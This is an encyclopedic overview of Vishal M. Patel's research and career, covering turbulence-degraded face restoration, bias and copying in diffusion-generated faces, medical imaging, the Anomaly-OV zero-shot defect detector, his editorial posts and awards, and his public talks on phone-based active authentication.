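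It is unclear whether AT-DDPM or LTT-GAN did better on LRFID because the paper reports inconsistent scores for AT-DDPM. The main table lists 62.2%, but the text puts AT-DDPM 1.2 points below LTT-GAN, which would make it 57.3%. In a separate test of the staged training, the complete method scored 54.8%, against 48.7% without the stages. All of these scores are well above the score for unrestored images.

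A restored face can also look realistic without being accurate. On a third test set, which used artificial turbulence, AT-DDPM's output resembled real faces more closely as a group than any rival's did. Yet by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares images pixel by pixel, the restored faces were slightly further from the true photographs than the distorted ones (22.41 against 22.76 decibels). Nair and colleagues pointed out that this measure favours blurry pictures. Still, someone using such a system for surveillance could mistake an invented detail for evidence.

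The lab has since tried other types of generative models for image restoration. RestoreVAR, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, handles several kinds of damage with an autoregressive model, which builds an image in stages, each based on the previous ones.

### Bias and copying in generated faces

Diffusion models that create faces from scratch may also produce some groups of people much more often than others, or nearly copy a real person's photograph from the training set. Malsha Perera and Patel published two journal papers on these problems in 2025, both listed on dblp. The first analyses bias in diffusion-made faces and ways to reduce it. The second uses rewards to reduce both bias and copying. Training with rewards generally means scoring a model's images and adjusting the model so that high-scoring ones become more common.

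It makes sense to treat the two problems together, because a model trained on only a few photographs of some group may repeat those photographs when it has to show that group more often. Other papers from the lab that year covered copying in video generators and removing copies while a diffusion model is running.

### Medical images

Patel has also returned to MRI, one of the subjects of his dissertation. In 2021 he, Pengfei Guo and three others used federated learning to reconstruct MRI scans. In this approach each hospital trains a model on its own scans and shares only the model's parameters, so the hospitals can learn from each other's data without exchanging patients' images. Later papers used newer types of network for the same task.

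His work with Sikder and Vedula is about videos of cataract surgery, in which a surgeon replaces the clouded lens of the eye. Their papers cover recognising the steps of an operation, assessing the surgeon's skill and choosing which videos are most worth labelling. CatVLM (2026) adapts a model that combines vision and language to follow the order of events in these videos. Another 2026 paper describes a way to generate artificial videos of nystagmus, an involuntary eye movement.

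A recent system for finding defects in manufactured goods also gives figures for brain scans.

### Finding defects without examples

Anomaly detection is close to open-set recognition, but the task is to detect a fault in an object, such as a scratch on a capsule. Most systems first need many pictures of normal capsules. A zero-shot system gets no pictures of the particular object beforehand. *Towards Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents a zero-shot system that also explains its decision in words. Jiacong Xu did most of the work as an intern at Honda Research Institute USA.

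Their system, Anomaly-OV, adds a specialised detector to an existing language model that accepts images. The detector divides a picture into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers v. From the whole picture, it also computes two further lists, d⁺ for what a defect in this object would look like and d⁻ for what normal would look like. It then gives each patch the score

m = exp(s⁺/τ) / [exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ)],

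where s⁺ and s⁻ measure how similar v is to d⁺ and d⁻, and τ controls how sharply the score reacts. If s⁺/τ is 2 and s⁻/τ is 0, the score is 0.88. Because d⁺ and d⁻ depend on the object, a hole can count as normal in a button and as a defect in a capsule.

The detector passes the most suspicious patches to the language model along with the full image. This helps because a large image can produce more than 7,000 patches, and a general model may not identify the ones that matter.

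To train the system, Xu and colleagues assembled a dataset called Anomaly-Instruct-125k. It includes 72,000 images they collected from the web with an image search and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested the detector by itself on nine collections, three of them medical. The scores are again AUROC.

| Test | Anomaly-OV's detector | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| BrainMRI (brain tumours) | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| HeadCT (bleeding in the head) | 97.6 | 93.4 |
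| Br35H (brain tumours) | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Average of all nine tests | 88.6 | 85.3 |

The detector had the best average but came second on both tumour collections. It was "zero-shot" only in the sense that it was not trained on examples from these three test sets, since its training data included medical scans from another collection.

Much of its lead came from the web images. Without them, its score on MVTec, a standard industrial test, fell from 94.0 to 88.5, below five of the competing methods. On HeadCT, its score fell from 97.6 to 91.2, below the best competing method. Xu and colleagues credited the extra data for most of its success.

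For the full system, they built a test of 1,761 industrial images, 1,000 of them with defects, and asked each model whether each image showed any defects. A model that always answered "yes" would be right 57% of the time. GPT-4 also graded how well each model described the defects and explained their likely causes.

| Model | Correct answers | Defects found | Grade for description | Grade for causes and prevention |
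|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 4.84 | 6.89 |
| Original language model | 71% | 56% | 3.57 | 5.44 |
| Anomaly-OV | 79% | 86% | 4.26 | 6.34 |

Anomaly-OV found more defects, but GPT-4o got better grades for its explanations. Those grades may favour GPT-4o because the reference answers were its own drafts, checked and corrected by people. In one example, GPT-4o identified the defect in some macaroni as pieces cut in half, while Anomaly-OV correctly identified a yellowish spot.

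The language model contributed little to the yes-or-no decision. The detector alone was right 78% of the time, and a version of Anomaly-OV with a much smaller language model also reached 79%. Xu and colleagues concluded that future work should improve the detector, which was limiting the system's performance.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these results don't show how Anomaly-OV compares with current models. *MMR-AD*, a 2026 paper on a large dataset for testing such models on industrial defects, still describes their general ability to detect anomalies as underexplored.

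## Editorial work, offices, awards and public statements

Patel has edited journals and held offices in professional societies since at least 2016. Most of this work is for the Signal Processing Society and the Biometrics Council of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association.

### Journals and committees

He took up his earliest known posts soon after moving to Rutgers. In mid-2016 he became programme co-chair of two biometrics conferences planned for 2017, according to *Dr. Vishal M Patel*, a web profile from 2018. Programme chairs organise reviews of submitted papers and choose which to accept. In September 2016 he became an associate editor of the IEEE Biometrics Compendium, an online publication that collected biometrics papers from other IEEE journals and conferences.

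In December 2016 he was elected to the Signal Processing Society's committee on information forensics and security, a field that includes biometrics and the detection of faked images. By 2021 he was on the society's machine learning committee. Committees like these organise reviewing for the society's conferences and nominate people for awards.

His later editorial posts were at larger journals. An associate editor usually picks the reviewers for a submitted paper, weighs their reports and recommends whether to publish it. He probably started at IEEE Signal Processing Magazine, which mainly publishes tutorials and surveys, between March 2017 and 2018. NYU's *Active User Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2017) listed his posts without the magazine that March, and the *Cross-Domain Biometric Recognition Workshop* included it in 2018.

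| Post | Dates | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Associate editor, IEEE Biometrics Compendium | From September 2016 | Probably over |
| Information Forensics and Security Technical Committee | 2017 to 2019 | Over |
| Associate editor, IEEE Signal Processing Magazine | By 2018, still in July 2021 | Probably over |
| Associate editor, Pattern Recognition | By July 2021 | Probably over |
| Machine Learning for Signal Processing committee | By July 2021 | Probably current |
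| Vice president for conferences, IEEE Biometrics Council | By July 2021 | Over |
| Associate editor, IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence | By 2026 | Probably current |

The two entries marked "probably current" come from the biography that the IAPR/IEEE Winter School on Biometrics published for his 2026 lecture. It still lists him as vice president for conferences, a post he no longer holds, so other parts may also be out of date. It does not list the Compendium, the magazine or Pattern Recognition.

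The IEEE Biometrics Council's vice president for conferences sits on its executive committee and chairs its conference committee. The Council's *Positions* lists the duties as inviting and judging conference proposals, overseeing the finances of Council-sponsored conferences, and longer-term planning. The Council's advisory committee elects the vice president for two years, and the work takes roughly one or two hours a week.

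Patel held the office by July 2021 and left it by the end of 2024 at the latest. In July 2024 the IEEE Biometrics Council invited nominations for a term starting in January 2025 (*Biometrics Council News*, 2024). Albert Ali Salah of Utrecht University holds the office until the end of 2026, and the Council's *Executive Committee* lists Patel as past chair of the conference committee.

His part in the 2025 changes at IEEE T-BIOM, the Council's own journal, is less certain. In January 2025 T-BIOM published a two-page notice, "IEEE T-BIOM Editorial Board Changes". dblp lists six authors for it, including Patel and the editor-in-chief, Mark Nixon. Patel and the other four were probably new associate editors, because the IEEE Biometrics Council had appointed nine associate editors for two years from January 2023, so their terms were ending then, and none of the five was among them. But the five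 could also have been leaving after terms that began at another time, and Patel's 2026 biography doesn't mention T-BIOM.

He was also one of seven editors of the proceedings of a workshop on language and multimodal models in medical imaging, held in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025.

### The invention award

In 2016, the year of his Navy award and Tyson professorship, Patel also shared the Jimmy H. C. Lin Invention Award with Rajeev Ranjan, one of Chellappa's doctoral students. The award, from Maryland's electrical and computer engineering department, goes to the department's team that does best in the university's Invention of the Year competition, according to the University of Maryland's *The Jimmy H. C. Lin Endowment for Entrepreneurship*.

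The invention was almost certainly HyperFace, a face analysis system by Chellappa, Ranjan and Patel. UMIACS reported that the university received 186 invention disclosures in 2015 and chose nine finalists, and that HyperFace won the information sciences category. The endowment's list of winners doesn't name the invention, but the award's rule and the two recipients both point to HyperFace.

HyperFace uses deep networks to do four things at once with an ordinary photograph or video frame:

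- find the faces;
- locate landmarks such as the centres of the eyes and the tip of the nose;
- estimate which way each head is turned;
- classify each person's gender.

Earlier systems handled these tasks separately. Chellappa said that HyperFace did each task better because it did them together. This is plausible because the answers depend on each other. If a head is turned to one side, for example, the tip of the nose is no longer midway between the eyes, so a network that has learned to estimate the angle can locate the nose more accurately.

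The prize was for the invention itself. Ranjan suggested possible future uses for the technology, ranging from diagnosing autism early to finding children who have been missing for years.

### Two early-career awards in 2021

Besides the NSF grant for his turbulence project, Patel won two awards for his research as a whole in 2021. The International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) gave him its Young Biometrics Investigator Award, which goes to a researcher under 40 whose work has had a major impact on biometrics. IAPR cited him for "advancing learning in biometrics and identity science".

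The award is given only in odd-numbered years, and Patel was its fifth winner since 2013. It comes with a cash prize and an invitation to give a plenary talk at a biometrics conference.

He later chaired the committee for the 2025 award, which went to Naser Damer. The committee must have at least three members, including the most recent winner, and the association's president must approve its choice. Nominees that year needed a doctorate from January 2015 or later, according to IAPR. An equivalent ten-year limit in 2021 would have narrowly excluded Patel, who finished his doctorate in 2010.

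The second award was the Pierre-Simon Laplace Early Career Technical Achievement Award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society. It recognises significant contributions to theory or practice over several years early in a career, according to the University of Rochester's *Professor Gonzalo Mateos selected for the 2021 IEEE Signal Processing Society* (2022). Patel received it "for contributions to image processing and machine learning for biometrics".

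Mateos won the same award that year for separate work on signal processing over networks. The society presented the 2021 awards at its 2022 conference in Singapore, so some accounts may give the later year.

### Prizes for papers

Patel and his co-authors received an honourable mention at the 2018 International Conference on Biometrics (ICB), as both the 2018 profile and the University of Maryland state. His short biographies sometimes don't distinguish between kinds of paper prize, and the 2026 one includes ICB 2018 in a list of best paper awards.

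| Year | Conference | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Biometrics: Theory, Applications and Systems (BTAS) | Best paper; best poster |
| 2016 | BTAS | Best poster |
| 2017 | Advanced Video and Signal-Based Surveillance (AVSS) | Best paper |
| 2018 | ICB | Honourable mention |
| 2018 | International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR) | Best student paper (two awards) |
| 2019 | AVSS | Best paper |
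| 2021 | International Conference on Image Processing (ICIP) | Unclear |

The ICIP entry is based on the 2026 biography, which gives the conference and year but not the kind of prize. The biography lists the ICB honourable mention the same way, so the ICIP prize may not have been for best paper either.

The biographies also omit the titles of the winning papers. The 2016 poster was "Active User Authentication for Smartphones: A Challenge Data Set and Benchmark Results", according to the University of Maryland's *ECE Students Advised by Rama Chellappa win Best Poster Award*. Patel presented it with Upal Mahbub and Sayantan Sarkar, two doctoral students at Maryland. The poster introduced a shared dataset on which researchers could compare systems that check a phone user's identity by several methods at once.

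*CNN-based Cascaded Multi-task Learning of High-level Prior and Density Estimation* (Sindagi and Patel, 2017), a paper on counting people in crowds, probably won the 2017 prize. It appeared at that year's AVSS conference, and the 2018 profile includes congratulations to Vishwanath Sindagi on the prize.

Crowds are hard to count because people close to the camera look much larger than people at the back. Sindagi and Patel's system estimates the number of people in each small area of the picture, called a density map, and adds up these values to get the count. If a picture has 2,000 areas with an average of 0.05 people in each, the total is 100.

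The system also learns to sort pictures into broad groups by crowd size, which gives a rough estimate of the total. Like HyperFace, it learns related tasks together so that one can help the other. Here the rough estimate should make the network less likely to get the scale of the whole scene badly wrong.

The two ICPR prizes in 2018 went to papers coauthored by Patel's students. The profile includes congratulations to Xing Di, Sindagi, Pramuditha Perera and Mahdi Abavisani by their first names.

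His group also won two competitions in the summer of 2018. He Zhang and Sindagi took first prize in the NTIRE challenge on removing haze from images, the problem that Zhang and Patel's dehazing network addressed the same year. Zhang also won a challenge on heterogeneous face recognition, the matching of faces across different kinds of image, such as infrared and ordinary photographs. Unlike the paper prizes, which were awarded among papers on different subjects, these challenges compared entries on the same task.

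### Talks and television

Patel discussed active authentication, the continuous identity checks he had worked on at Maryland, in several public appearances in 2017. In March he gave a talk at NYU on recognising users by their behaviour and faces, and on detecting an intruder quickly with fewer false alarms.

It is hard to check a phone user's identity both quickly and reliably. Suppose a phone checks every ten seconds and wrongly rejects its owner 1% of the time. At 360 checks an hour, it would lock the owner out three or four times an hour. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce false alarms to about one in every 28 hours of use if the errors were independent, but it would give a thief at least ten more seconds. In practice, the errors often aren't independent. For example, a face check may fail every time in a dark room.

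In July, CBS This Morning Saturday showed his work to a general audience. Patel had a student walk across the Rutgers campus with a phone and hand it to a second student, who walked back. The phone's accelerometer, which measures movement, recorded clearly different signals for the two. The difference was "enough to identify who the person is walking", Patel said in CBS News' *Will biometrics "active authentication" help do away with passwords?*

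The demonstration was easy to follow but much simpler than the real task. It only involved telling two known people apart, which is a closed-set task. A phone must also reject strangers, including one who happens to walk like its owner. CBS reported that no single method works well enough alone, but that a combination should. Besides walking, the phone could use its owner's scrolling, keystroke timing, word choice and punctuation.

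The programme also covered the obstacles. Constant monitoring could drain the battery, and some methods fail in certain settings. Other methods might put users off, especially ones that learn a person's daily routine. Patel acknowledged that such data can help predict where someone will be later in the day. When the reporter, Brook Silva-Braga, said many people would find this creepy, he replied, "That's right, it is creepy, but it is very powerful."

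CBS quoted Joseph Atick, a pioneer of face recognition, rather than Patel on how to limit the use of such data. Atick said that tracking users is too valuable to marketers for technology companies to regulate themselves, and that people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. The safeguard CBS described was a guarantee that biometric data never leaves the device. This would prevent a company from collecting the data centrally, but the phone would still hold a detailed record of its owner's habits.

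In September 2017, Patel gave a keynote on active authentication at a European conference on intelligence and security informatics, held at the Hellenic Air Force Academy in Greece.

His lecture at the 2026 winter school was titled "Generative Biometrics". It probably drew on his laboratory's recent work with generative models, such as Perera and Patel's two T-BIOM papers on bias and copying in artificial faces. The lab also works on preventing misuse. In 2025 Patel co-wrote two papers on concept erasing, which alters an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. One of them, STEREO, presents a method designed to keep working when users try to get the erased content back.
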